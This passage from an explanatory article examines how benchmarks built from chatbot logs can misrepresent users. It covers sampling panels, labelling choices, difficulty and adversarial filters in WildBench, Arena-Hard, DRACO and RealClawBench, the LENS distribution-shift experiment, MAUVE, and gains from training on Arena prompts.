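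The largest project of this kind is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 volunteers in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT chats, from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects based on the user's messages. Health and medicine was the most common, ahead of work and image-making. Only 49% of the panel had any conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject, so about half of these users would contribute nothing to a set of health prompts.

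A full year of data also shows that questions about schoolwork climb in late August, fall by half over the winter break and fade again in summer. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers April to August, so it misses the autumn term. A benchmark built from it could contain too few homework questions even if the logged users had been typical.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied ChatGPT use in countries where it was growing fastest. They recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks, and these users donated 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations, depending on the country. Across all four countries, work accounted for 20.8% and coursework for 19.6%. People on Clickworker are often students or gig workers and seldom have salaried office jobs, so the researchers expect that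 office workers would use ChatGPT more for work, and in different ways.

Under OpenAI's categories, usage in the four countries looked much like ChatGPT usage worldwide. Larger differences appeared when the researchers used software to group each country's conversations by meaning. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Current affairs came second in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Ways to earn money online were in the top five in India and Pakistan, and religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil. A benchmark could therefore match the worldwide share of "writing" or "practical guidance" exactly and still contain hardly any of what people in Pakistan or Nigeria ask.

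*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) covers Gemini users through a panel obtained from a company that pays volunteers for their data. The panel holds 1.53 million prompts from August to October 2025, sent by 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India. Gemini received 9% of the American prompts and 19% of the Indian ones. The researchers, who work at a consultancy, analysed only conversations about money. About half the users had at least one such conversation, mostly to get information or weigh up a choice, and hardly anyone asked the chatbot to carry out a transaction.

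The panel's membership is more useful here than its financial findings, because Bilal and colleagues compared it with population statistics:

| | Panel | General population |
|---|---|---|
| US: women | 58.1% | 51.0% |
| US: aged 18 to 34 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| US: household income under $50,000 | 52.0% | 30.2% |
| India: men | 76.5% | 51.3% |
| India: aged 18 to 34 | 89.4% | 41.2% |

Bilal and colleagues reply that active chatbot users would be a better yardstick than the general population, since such users are known to be younger. That is reasonable if the target population is people who already use chatbots, but if it is the public, the table shows a shortfall of older people. The sex imbalance also complicates comparison between the two countries, because the American panel has too many women and the Indian panel has far too many men. The Indian donors recruited separately through Clickworker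 were 77.2% male, nearly the same share as in the Indian panel. That could reflect who uses chatbots in India or who signs up there for paid online tasks.

### How the label changes the share

Rutgers University has published two estimates of how often people ask ChatGPT about health. When a language model assigned each conversation one main subject, health accounted for 10.2% of conversations. The share was 22% when a classifier checked whether each conversation was about health at all.

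The wider count includes emotional support, which accounts for a fifth of those health conversations. Without it, health still makes up about 17.6% of all conversations, so the broader definition explains only part of the jump. Most of the rest presumably comes from conversations that involve health but are mainly about something else. A request for a week of low-salt dinners, for example, could count as cooking under one rule and as health under the other. Bilal and colleagues had the same difficulty because a single session often covered several unrelated subjects, and they split long sessions before labelling them.

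The donated histories from the four countries give an even tighter test, because the users, dates and product are identical. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted health conversations in two ways in their general study and in a third way in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026):

| How the researchers counted health | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single health cluster | 8.0% | 9.2% |
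| All clusters with health-related names | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| Conversations selected for the safety study | 7.1% | 11.6% |

The Brazilian share nearly doubles from the lowest count to the highest, but Brazil is ahead of India in every row, so the direction of the difference between the countries is much more certain than its size. The same caution applies to comparisons between a chat log and ChatGPT's traffic. If two teams used different labels, a gap of a few points means very little. Only a gap as wide as the one for Doing in the Australian comparison is likely to remain if the labels change.

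Classifiers also make mistakes. One of the two researchers labelled 194 of the donated conversations by hand and agreed with the model's labels for work, coursework and personal use 88% of the time. But only 35% of the conversations that the model labelled "Expressing" belonged in that category. The study finds that Expressing grew to about a fifth of conversations in every country. With that error rate, correctly labelled cases would make up only about 7% of all conversations, plus some that the model missed. Most of the mislabelled conversations seem to combine a personal disclosure with a request, as when someone describes their symptoms and then asks what a new medicine does, which doesn't fit well into a scheme that allows one label per conversation.

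### Habits that users form with a model

Prompts in a log also reflect what users have learned from using the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues studied this in WildChat by following 7,955 people who had each opened more than three sessions with a request. They separated the task in each opening prompt ("write a Python program which...") from the wording around it ("please", "I need", "can you"). They counted a task or wording as a new type if it differed enough from everything that user had sent before.

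Users brought new kinds of task at a steady rate, about two for every three sessions, but almost stopped trying new wordings after the first five or so sessions. According to formulas fitted to core users, someone with 20 sessions has brought about 14 kinds of task but used only three or four wordings. Different users settled on different wordings, so there was no sign that everyone eventually discovers a single best way to write a prompt.

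Users' early wording also predicted their later wording. Among people who wrote "please" in their first five sessions, 29% of later prompts contained it, compared with 2.5% among everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, early users' later prompts contained the term 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as other people's. The ratio was 2.2 for the letter "b", a meaningless comparison.

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which the first few attempts set a habit. The obvious alternative is that polite people are polite from the start. They fitted a statistical model that allows each user a personal baseline, and early use of "please" still mattered. But early use is itself a sign of a polite person, so the model can't fully separate the two explanations, and the researchers say their data cannot establish causes. Under either explanation, a benchmark that takes twenty prompts from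 one regular user gets many tasks but little variety in how they are phrased.

There is better evidence that the model affects what users ask. When WildChat users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again, as if they were testing what the new model would accept. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim et al., 2026) examined how often people with personal questions ask chatbots for a verdict or decision instead of information. In 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a long-running study, those who had talked to a sycophantic or biased model asked for verdicts and decisions more often. A sycophantic chatbot's log may therefore contain more questions like "Should I leave him?" than a log of the same people talking to a blunter one.

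Donated chat histories show how individuals change over a longer period. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations labelled Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points overall, and it rose for 81% of the users. Newcomers can't explain the rise, because the same people were compared. The size of the rise is doubtful because the label has poor accuracy. The researchers also cannot tell whether users learned that giving more personal context brings better answers or whether newer models led them to share more.

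People who adapt less may also leave sooner. Zhu and colleagues found that users who tried a wider range of wordings early on stayed active for longer, so the log is weighted towards them.

### People who leave no log

All of these studies start from people who use a chatbot, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella required participants to be active ChatGPT users. According to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults. They also cite a survey from late 2024 in which 28% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, more than used any other chatbot. Use has grown since then, and Cheng and colleagues put the number of monthly users of conversational AI at more than 1 billion, which is still a minority of the world's adults.

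The newest users give some idea of who was missing from earlier logs. Users aged 65 and over tripled their share of ChatGPT messages in just over two years, but they still send only 2.7%, far below their share of the adult population in most countries. This must be partly because older people are less likely to use ChatGPT, and may be partly because those who do send fewer messages. Other people use AI in forms that these studies cannot record. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that someone who gets answers from an assistant inside WhatsApp or a search engine has no ChatGPT history to donate.

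Surveys can count such people but can't reliably show what prompts they would write. Even regular users misjudge their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues analysed the chat histories of 52 donors and found that the donors had underestimated how often they asked a chatbot to judge or decide for them. Many were surprised by the figures. Someone who has never used a chatbot would have to guess at requests they have had no reason to make.

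## What benchmark builders keep from the logs

Builders discard almost everything in a log. In 2024, WildBench kept 1,024 tasks from about a million conversations, and Arena-Hard kept 500 prompts from 200,000. Much of the discarded material is repetitive or unusable, but builders also look for hard prompts, since a greeting that every model answers well doesn't help rank the models. If hard prompts are more common in some topics than in others, a difficulty filter changes the topic mix, even when the log's users are typical.

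Suppose a log of 1,000 prompts has exactly the same topics as the target population, and the filter keeps 30% of the coding prompts and 5% of the advice prompts:

| | In the log | Filter keeps | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 (20%) | 30% | 60 (60%) |
| Advice | 800 (80%) | 5% | 40 (40%) |

The filter raises coding from a fifth of the prompts to three-fifths, the same mix that put the wrong model first in the invented ranking above. The ratio of coding prompts to other prompts starts at 1 to 4, and it becomes 6 to 4 because the filter keeps coding prompts six times as often. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a looser filter that kept 60% of coding prompts and 10% of the others would produce the same mix. Builders can measure this kind of skew because they still have the prompts they rejected.

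### WildBench

Lin and colleagues started from the original WildChat release and applied these steps in order:

1. They removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, and conversations with more than five turns.
2. They removed conversations that were toxic or not in English.
3. They removed near-duplicates, using a cosine similarity above 0.9 as the cut-off.
4. They kept only the last conversation from each device.
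5. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rated each task from "very easy" to "very hard", and the team dropped tasks that all three called easy or very easy.
6. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, aiming for a mix of task categories similar to WildChat's.
7. Human reviewers, helped by GPT-4-Turbo's summaries of the requests, removed nonsensical tasks and left 1,024.

The fourth step stops heavy users from dominating the benchmark, because someone with 200 conversations counts no more than someone with one. The fifth is a fairly mild difficulty filter, since it keeps any task that at least one of the three models rates above "easy".

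The sixth step should prevent the kind of skew in the table above. Lin and colleagues describe the resulting distribution of tasks as natural, but their supporting chart compares WildBench with two other benchmarks and omits WildChat. Even a perfect match with WildChat would apply only to each category's share of the prompts, not to their difficulty. If the builder in the invented example restored the 20/80 mix after filtering, the advice prompts would still come from the hardest 5% of advice requests and the coding prompts from the hardest 30% of coding requests.

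GPT-4-Turbo had a lot of influence over WildBench. Besides rating difficulty, it helped write the checklists, judged the answers and was one of the three baseline models.

### Arena-Hard

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard with BenchBuilder, an automatic pipeline designed to find good test prompts without human reviewers. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. Software grouped the remaining prompts by meaning into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.

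The team discarded every prompt with fewer than six points and every topic with an average below five, which left more than 500 topics. They picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in the same way, only 17.9% reached the required six points out of seven. It gave 39% of the prompts the point for technical accuracy and 35% the point for problem-solving. A prompt that lacks both can score at most five, so many everyday requests could not qualify, however specific and practical they were. Game development and mathematical proofs were among the high-scoring topics, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

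The skew toward coding appears to be large. Lin and colleagues counted more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging, whereas programming made up about 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed from the same website. These figures suggest that a coding prompt was about three times as likely as any other prompt to be selected, but this estimate is rough because the two teams used different categories and studied different sets of prompts. The sampling method may also have contributed. Each chosen topic supplied two prompts regardless of its size, so the amount of coding in the benchmark depended partly on how many topics the software had divided coding into.

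The case for the filter is that it produces a much better ranking from a small number of prompts. Li and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with Chatbot Arena's own ranking, which comes from human votes. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order:

| Source of prompts | Filtered | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 500 prompts | 0.95 | 0.65 and 0.73 (two samples) |
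| WildChat, 250 prompts | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Random samples of Chatbot Arena's prompts have roughly the right topics for predicting its ranking, so they probably predict it poorly because of noise. On an easy prompt, both answers are good and the LLM judge has little basis for choosing between them. A builder who can use only 500 prompts therefore has a good reason to filter out the easy ones. But the ranking is based on votes from visitors to the same website, so the comparison can't show whether it would hold for other people.

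The filter also affects the size of a model's lead. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each quality score and found that the stronger model's win rate over the weaker one tended to rise with the score. A model that beats another by a wide margin on Arena-Hard may have a much smaller lead on the prompts in the full log, even if the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed

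GPT-4-Turbo rated prompts for WildBench and Arena-Hard, but a prompt could be included even if GPT-4-Turbo answered it well. Some builders select prompts that a particular model gets wrong, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 100 prompts, and 12 of those prompts are the same. If the builder keeps the 20 prompts that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 40%, although both scored 80% on the full set.

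Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used four sets of questions with known answers and each of 18 language models in turn as the filter. Their method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using the model's internal numerical representation of each question as input. It removes the questions that enough of these classifiers answer correctly, and repeats until few easy questions remain.

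Filtering made every set harder. On one, which asks how two sentences are logically related, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would have scored about 33%. All but the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, also fell several places in the ranking when they were used as the filter, and none rose.

The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of this was noise, because when most scores lie between 35% and 45%, a handful of questions can move a model several places. The filter also kept an unusually large share of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer, so some of the "hard" questions may have been ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The same could happen with chat logs, where a model may fail on a prompt simply because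 nobody could tell what the user wanted.

The models in that experiment predate ChatGPT. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a related test on recent chat models, but used multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges instead of logged prompts. To remove questions that a model could answer without reading them, Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders, and dropped each question it answered correctly at least five times.

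With the question hidden, Haiku answered 38.3% of the full set correctly, but only 20.4% of the 8,128 questions left after filtering, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone. Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to lose more accuracy from the filter, though the correlation was only 0.58 across the eleven models left after excluding one that almost always answered A.

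The penalty was much less obvious when the models were given the questions. Haiku scored 23 points lower on a sample of the surviving questions than on a sample of the rejected ones, but three other models lost more, including Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 8B, which lost 27 to 28 points each. A filter can therefore penalize a model heavily on the behaviour the filter selects for without hurting that model more than others on the wider task.

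Builders can also reduce the penalty by filtering with several models. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, selected grammar items that models on a panel from five companies had got wrong. To check for bias, its developers separately examined the items that would have qualified without the panel's OpenAI model, GPT-4o. If including GPT-4o had lowered the scores of OpenAI's models, those models should have scored higher on these items, but they scored 0.014 lower on a scale with a maximum of 1. Google's models scored 0.022 higher in the equivalent test, which is less than the margin of error for a single model. The developers still advise caution about the scores of panel models and related models.

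### DRACO's dissatisfied users

Benchmark builders can use a thumbs-down from a user, like a failed test, to identify difficult requests. Perplexity did this to build *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The team randomly sampled 1,000 difficult English requests to Perplexity's own system from September and October 2025, counting a request as difficult if the user had given a thumbs-down or shown signs of dissatisfaction.

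A language model then rewrote the requests to remove personal details and make them clearer and broader. In one of the paper's examples, it expanded a question about the pay of Google's chief executive to include Meta and Apple. Another filter kept only tasks that were objective, limited in scope and challenging. The team drew 100 of these to match the mix of ten subject areas among Perplexity's users. The mix of subjects may therefore be realistic, even though the tasks are rewritten versions of what users typed.

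Experts wrote the marking criteria and had to revise them whenever Perplexity's system scored above 90% on a task. About 45% of the tasks needed this revision.

The benchmark's builders chose requests that had disappointed Perplexity's users and toughened the criteria when Perplexity's system did well. Both choices should have lowered the system's score, but it still came first with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search at 59.8% and Google's Gemini Deep Research at 59.0%. One likely reason is that the tested version ran on a newer model than the one that had disappointed users, so it wouldn't necessarily repeat the old failures.

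Other choices may have favoured Perplexity. The requests came from people who had chosen its product, and the rewriting added the kinds of context that Zhong and colleagues had linked to successful results on that product. Perplexity's system may also be better at this work. The scores alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Tasks that software can check

WildBench and Arena-Hard date from a time when most chatbots only wrote text, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones that filtered and judged their prompts. Prosa still applies a similar method to chat prompts, but other log-based benchmarks from 2026 test agents, which are models that carry out a job by running commands, searching or editing files. An agent's work can produce a result that a program can check, such as repaired code. Checking by program avoids the need for an LLM judge, but it also restricts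 which requests the benchmark can include.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, started with the logs of OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work with a user's files and tools:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions that used tools | 76,155 |
| After cleaning | 40,713 |
| High quality | 6,995 |
| A program can score the result | 5,260 |
| Candidate tasks | 414 |
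| Final tasks | 281 |

For each task, Lv and colleagues rebuilt the files the agent would need, rewrote the request so that it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the outcome. They removed tasks that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement, as well as tasks that depended on a private service for which they could not create a substitute. They warn that their checks may miss whether code is well designed or easy to maintain.

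All the sessions came from employees of the organisation that ran this installation of OpenClaw, although the paper refers to real users. The sampling frame is therefore one workforce, as it is for Cursor's internal benchmark.

Lv and colleagues did more than most builders to measure how their filters changed the mix of sessions. They compared the 76,155 tool-using sessions with the final 281 tasks using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The divergence was below 0.045 for task type and for the numbers of user turns, available tools and tool calls.

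The match looks weaker when the paper compares several benchmarks with the same sessions. RealClawBench's divergence is 0.146 in this comparison, and about 27% of its tasks would have to change category to reproduce the original mix. This comparison presumably uses finer categories. RealClawBench is still far closer to the sessions than SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repairs, which has a divergence of 0.615. None of these measures covers difficulty, so the surviving tasks could be easier or harder than the typical session of the same type.

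Small changes in the task mix matter at the top of the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 65.0%. GPT-5.5 was about four points better at creating files, while Opus was about four points better at answering questions about data and code. Replacing a tenth of the tasks, all from the question category, with file-creation tasks would have made the two models level. Lv and colleagues also define a score that weights each category by its share of the logged sessions, but their main ranking uses the plain average.

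### Requests left as users wrote them

K-Bench avoids these problems by sampling scientists' requests at random, without filtering for difficulty or requiring that a program can check the result. The sample still contained few easy tasks. By majority vote of three LLM judges, all nine models succeeded on only 6 of the 178 tasks, and no model succeeded on 22 others. Whether a benchmark needs a difficulty filter evidently depends on the log, since requests to a scientific research assistant are already demanding, while a random sample from a public chatbot site includes many greetings.

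K-Bench kept both short and long requests, so its results suggest what a filter would have done. All nine models scored lower on the longest quarter of the prompts than on the shortest quarter. On a ten-point scale, the top model, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 0.8 points lower, while nemotron-3-ultra scored 3.4 points lower. A filter that selected long prompts because they are hard would therefore widen the gap between these two models. Difficulty filters may also help explain why WildBench's requests average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark with simpler tasks.

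K-Bench has no answer key or checking program, so it depends entirely on its judges. Brueckner and colleagues had each judge rate whether the scientist who made the request would be satisfied without any follow-up. The strictest judge rated 22.2% of the answers as meeting this standard, compared with 48.9% for the most lenient. gpt-5.6-sol ranks first on the judges' average score, but it was also one of the three judges, and it scored claude-opus-5 about 1.8 points lower than the other two did. Both of those judges ranked claude-opus-5 first, so Brueckner and colleagues treat first place as undecided.

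Even when a benchmark keeps a request unchanged, it may test models under different conditions from those in which the user wrote it. K-Dense Web users had a product with access to more than 200 databases and special instructions for scientific work. The nine models received the same messages and attachments but had only general tools such as web search. Some users may have asked for things because the product could look them up, which would make their requests harder for a model without those databases.

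Random sampling is also a poor way to test rare but serious situations. A type of request that makes up one in a thousand requests has only about a one-in-six chance of appearing in a sample of 178. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, and that the company therefore also tests ChatGPT on especially difficult cases. A low score on such a test can reveal a serious danger, but it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

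## Experiments that change the users behind the prompts

A chat log doesn't show what people outside the service would have asked, but researchers can imitate the problem by splitting one log into groups of users and treating one group as the outsiders. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this with WildChat in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* to test whether a model trained on some people's prompts still works well for other people. This is related to, but different from, the question of whether a benchmark made from some people's prompts holds for others.

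### The LENS experiment

Seegmiller and Preum call their method LENS. They started from the original WildChat release, minus toxic conversations and messages with personal information, and kept the first message and first answer of each conversation labelled as English. After removing exact duplicates they had about 479,000 pairs, which they divided in three ways:

| Split | Groups | Prompts per training set | Settings |
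|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts | 10,000 | 64 |
| Type of user | 8 groups, by when a user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day | 10,000 | 56 |
| Place | 9 cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo | 5,000 | 72 |

Each of the 192 settings pairs a training set with test prompts from a different group and compares two copies of the same small model head to head on those prompts. The mismatched copy learns from the other group's prompts, and the matched copy (the "oracle" in the paper) from prompts in the test group. Both learn by imitating the answers that OpenAI's models gave in the log. In the time split, the mismatched copy learns from everything up to some earlier period, and the matched copy from everything up to and including the test period.

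Seegmiller and Preum used three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3. They trained each on 27 mismatched training sets, producing 81 mismatched models. In each setting, GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to 100 test prompts and picked a winner or declared a tie. The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts counts each training set once for every setting that uses it. Together, the 27 sets contain at most 225,000 prompts.

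### What MAUVE measures

To measure how much the groups' prompts differed, Seegmiller and Preum relied mainly on MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for the similarity of two sets of texts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine-written text with human writing. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers.
2. Software pools the two sets and sorts all the texts into clusters with similar numbers.
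3. For each set, the software counts what share of the texts falls into each cluster. Call the two lists of shares P and Q.
4. It blends the lists into R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is between 0 and 1, and calculates how far P and Q each are from the blend.
5. It repeats this for many values of λ, plots the results as a curve and takes the area under the curve.

The distance in the fourth step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

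KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) × log(P(j)/R(j))

where the sum runs over the clusters j. It is 0 when P and R are identical. The blend is necessary because comparing P with Q directly gives an infinite result if P has texts in a cluster where Q has none. Before plotting, the software converts each divergence to exp(−c × KL), with c a fixed constant, so that a divergence of 0 becomes 1 and a very large one becomes almost 0. Two sets with the same share of texts in every cluster score 1, and sets that have hardly any clusters in common score close to 0.

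MAUVE measures a difference in prompt mix and doesn't measure how models perform, so the models could rank the same even when the score is close to 0.

The score also depends on how it is computed. Pillutla and colleagues found it robust to the choice of language model and clustering method. But *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival measure, found that the score changed with the number of texts and clusters and had not settled even at 5,000 texts. *SOL* also tested the version LENS uses, which represents each text by the average of the numbers for its tokens. That score was already near zero when stray markers were inserted at a rate of 10%, and it couldn't distinguish moderate from severe damage. Seegmiller and Preum compared 1,000 prompts from each group and also scored random splits of WildChat, which gives a sensible reference point for the other figures.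 But a value near zero may be a poor guide to how large a difference is.

### Similar prompts, large losses

These are the averages over all settings and all three base models. The last three columns give the mismatched copy's record against the matched copy:

| Split | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
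| Random | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The types of user differ slightly less than the time periods do, as measured by MAUVE, but a copy mismatched by user type loses twice as often as one mismatched by time. The smaller difference between user types doesn't seem to be specific to MAUVE, because a measure of shared wording gives 0.49 for user types and only 0.24 for time periods. Random splits score 0.57, not far above user types.

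Part of the contrast comes from the design, because the two copies in the time split learn from overlapping periods. In an example from Seegmiller and Preum, a copy trained on periods 0 to 3 was compared with a copy trained on periods 0 to 7, using test prompts from period 7. The first copy lost 53% of the comparisons. But the periods are equal in size, so about half of the second copy's training prompts also came from periods 0 to 3, and only an eighth came from period 7. When the split is by type of user, the matched copy trains only on prompts from the test group, and the mismatched copy trains only on prompts from outside it. The time results therefore understate the effect of a clean separation between periods.

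Comparing the split by user type with the split by place is fairer, because neither has this overlap. MAUVE falls from 0.61 for user types to 0.05 for places, and the loss rate rises by one point. The loss rate had little room to rise further, since the mismatched copy was already winning only 2% of the time. Within a single kind of split, MAUVE is somewhat informative. In the time split, both the measured difference and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap between training and testing. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo copy lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts instead of the usual 88%. A builder could reasonably use MAUVE to detect that a log's users have changed, but not to predict how much a model's results will suffer.

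### Why the losses might be so large

An 87% loss rate in LENS is surprisingly high for two copies of one model trained on data from the same website. Even GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 52% of Zheng and colleagues' high-rated prompts, though that comparison used different judges and prompts.

Better training data in some groups can't explain this result, because Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of user groups in both directions, and a copy that was simply better would not have lost in either. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first is also an unlikely cause, because the same preference should have affected the time results, where the copies were nearly tied.

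Repeated templates are a more promising explanation. Seegmiller and Preum removed only exact duplicates, so a heavy user's template survives as long as some of the text changes each time. They put no prompt in both the matched copy's training set and the test set, but they split the prompts within each group at random, so one user's prompts could appear in both. The matched copy could therefore be trained and tested on the same template. When they read a sample of prompts from high-volume users, they found several uses of one such template, which asks for a very short reply to post in a discussion.

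Individual users may also explain some of the differences between places. Both Pennsylvania prompts printed in the paper ask for a script about college sport, and both Massachusetts prompts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. Each pair looks like the work of one prolific user, though four examples can't prove it. One Paris prompt is in French, so the English filter missed at least one prompt, and some of the difference between places comes from language.

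Templates are very unlikely to account for the whole loss. If the matched copy had an advantage only on templated prompts and the two copies were equally good on everything else, the mismatched copy would win as often as it lost on the other prompts. Since it won only 2% of all comparisons, about 85% of the test prompts would have to be templated. That share is implausible for people who sent few prompts, and the loss rate varied so little between settings that the groups of such people must have had similar losses.

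One further test would put each user entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Another would run the same contest between copies trained on random splits, for which Seegmiller and Preum report MAUVE but no loss rates. Until someone runs these tests, the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

The result is still relevant to benchmarks. When two copies of a model are trained on different groups of users, each beats the other on prompts from its own group. If the copies were rival products, the choice of test users would decide which ranked first. But they were small models, each specialised in one group's requests. Companies train their chatbots on much broader material, so LENS doesn't show that models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would swap ranks if a benchmark drew on different users.

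### Training on Chatbot Arena's prompts

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, kept the test and the opponent fixed and changed only the training data. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere, each for the same number of steps. Data from Chatbot Arena made up none of the first version's training examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version then answered the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, the benchmark that Li and colleagues filtered from Chatbot Arena's log, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

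| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed. With 500 prompts, random error in a win rate is about two percentage points, so it does not explain the improvement. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to Arena's prompts.

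MMLU is a weak control for that conclusion, because almost any training on open-ended conversation might raise the Arena-Hard result without changing an exam score. The Arena data could have taught the model a chatty, thorough style that GPT-4o scores highly no matter who wrote the prompt. A better control would have been a set of open-ended prompts from a different group of users, scored by the same judge.

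Repeated prompts may also have helped. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that removing duplicates eliminated an average of 20% of each month's prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. With that much repetition, the training data probably contained prompts very similar to some in Arena-Hard.

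LMArena, the team behind the leaderboard, objected to how the 112% figure was used. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes, and argues that the experiment therefore doesn't support any claim about Chatbot Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the claim in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that training on Arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking there. Singh and colleagues had relied on the 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the leaderboard, but that correlation describes models in general, and a model trained on Arena's prompts might rise on one and not the other. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. LMArena is defending its own leaderboard, and several of the researchers who criticised it work at Cohere, which submits models to it.

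The objection doesn't affect what the experiment shows about benchmarks made from logs, because Arena-Hard is one. A company that trains on its users' chats has an advantage on any benchmark made from similar chats. Such a benchmark includes the kinds of prompts the company's model has trained on most, so in the bias formula, inclusion is correlated with the model's lead over other models. If Perplexity trains on its users' requests, this could be another reason its system came first on DRACO. The ChatGPT conversations that Chatterji and colleagues sampled would carry the same risk if used as a benchmark, since they all came from people whose chats OpenAI was free to train on.

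The size of the advantage for a leading model is much less clear. Singh and colleagues think their figures are too low, because some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data as they used, and because they did not try to find the best training recipe. But a leading model has already learned from so many conversations that more of them may add little. Nearly three-quarters of the gain in the experiment came from the first 30% of Arena data, so a competitor with even a modest supply of similar prompts, perhaps from a public log, might get most of the same benefit.

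### Ranking current models for different users

No published study appears to have used the same judge to rank the same set of current models on prompts from two different user populations. Several studies come close, but they either change something else along with the users or don't change the users at all.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varies the mix of subjects in collections of existing test questions. In both English and Korean, a model's ranks change by a statistically significant amount in just over half of the comparisons, although the broad order of the leaderboard can stay the same. The experiment isolates the effect of the mix, but the mixes don't represent groups of users. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose which kinds of LMArena prompt matter to them and see how the ranking changes. They tried it with ten practitioners, whose choices reflect their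 own needs, not those of a wider population.

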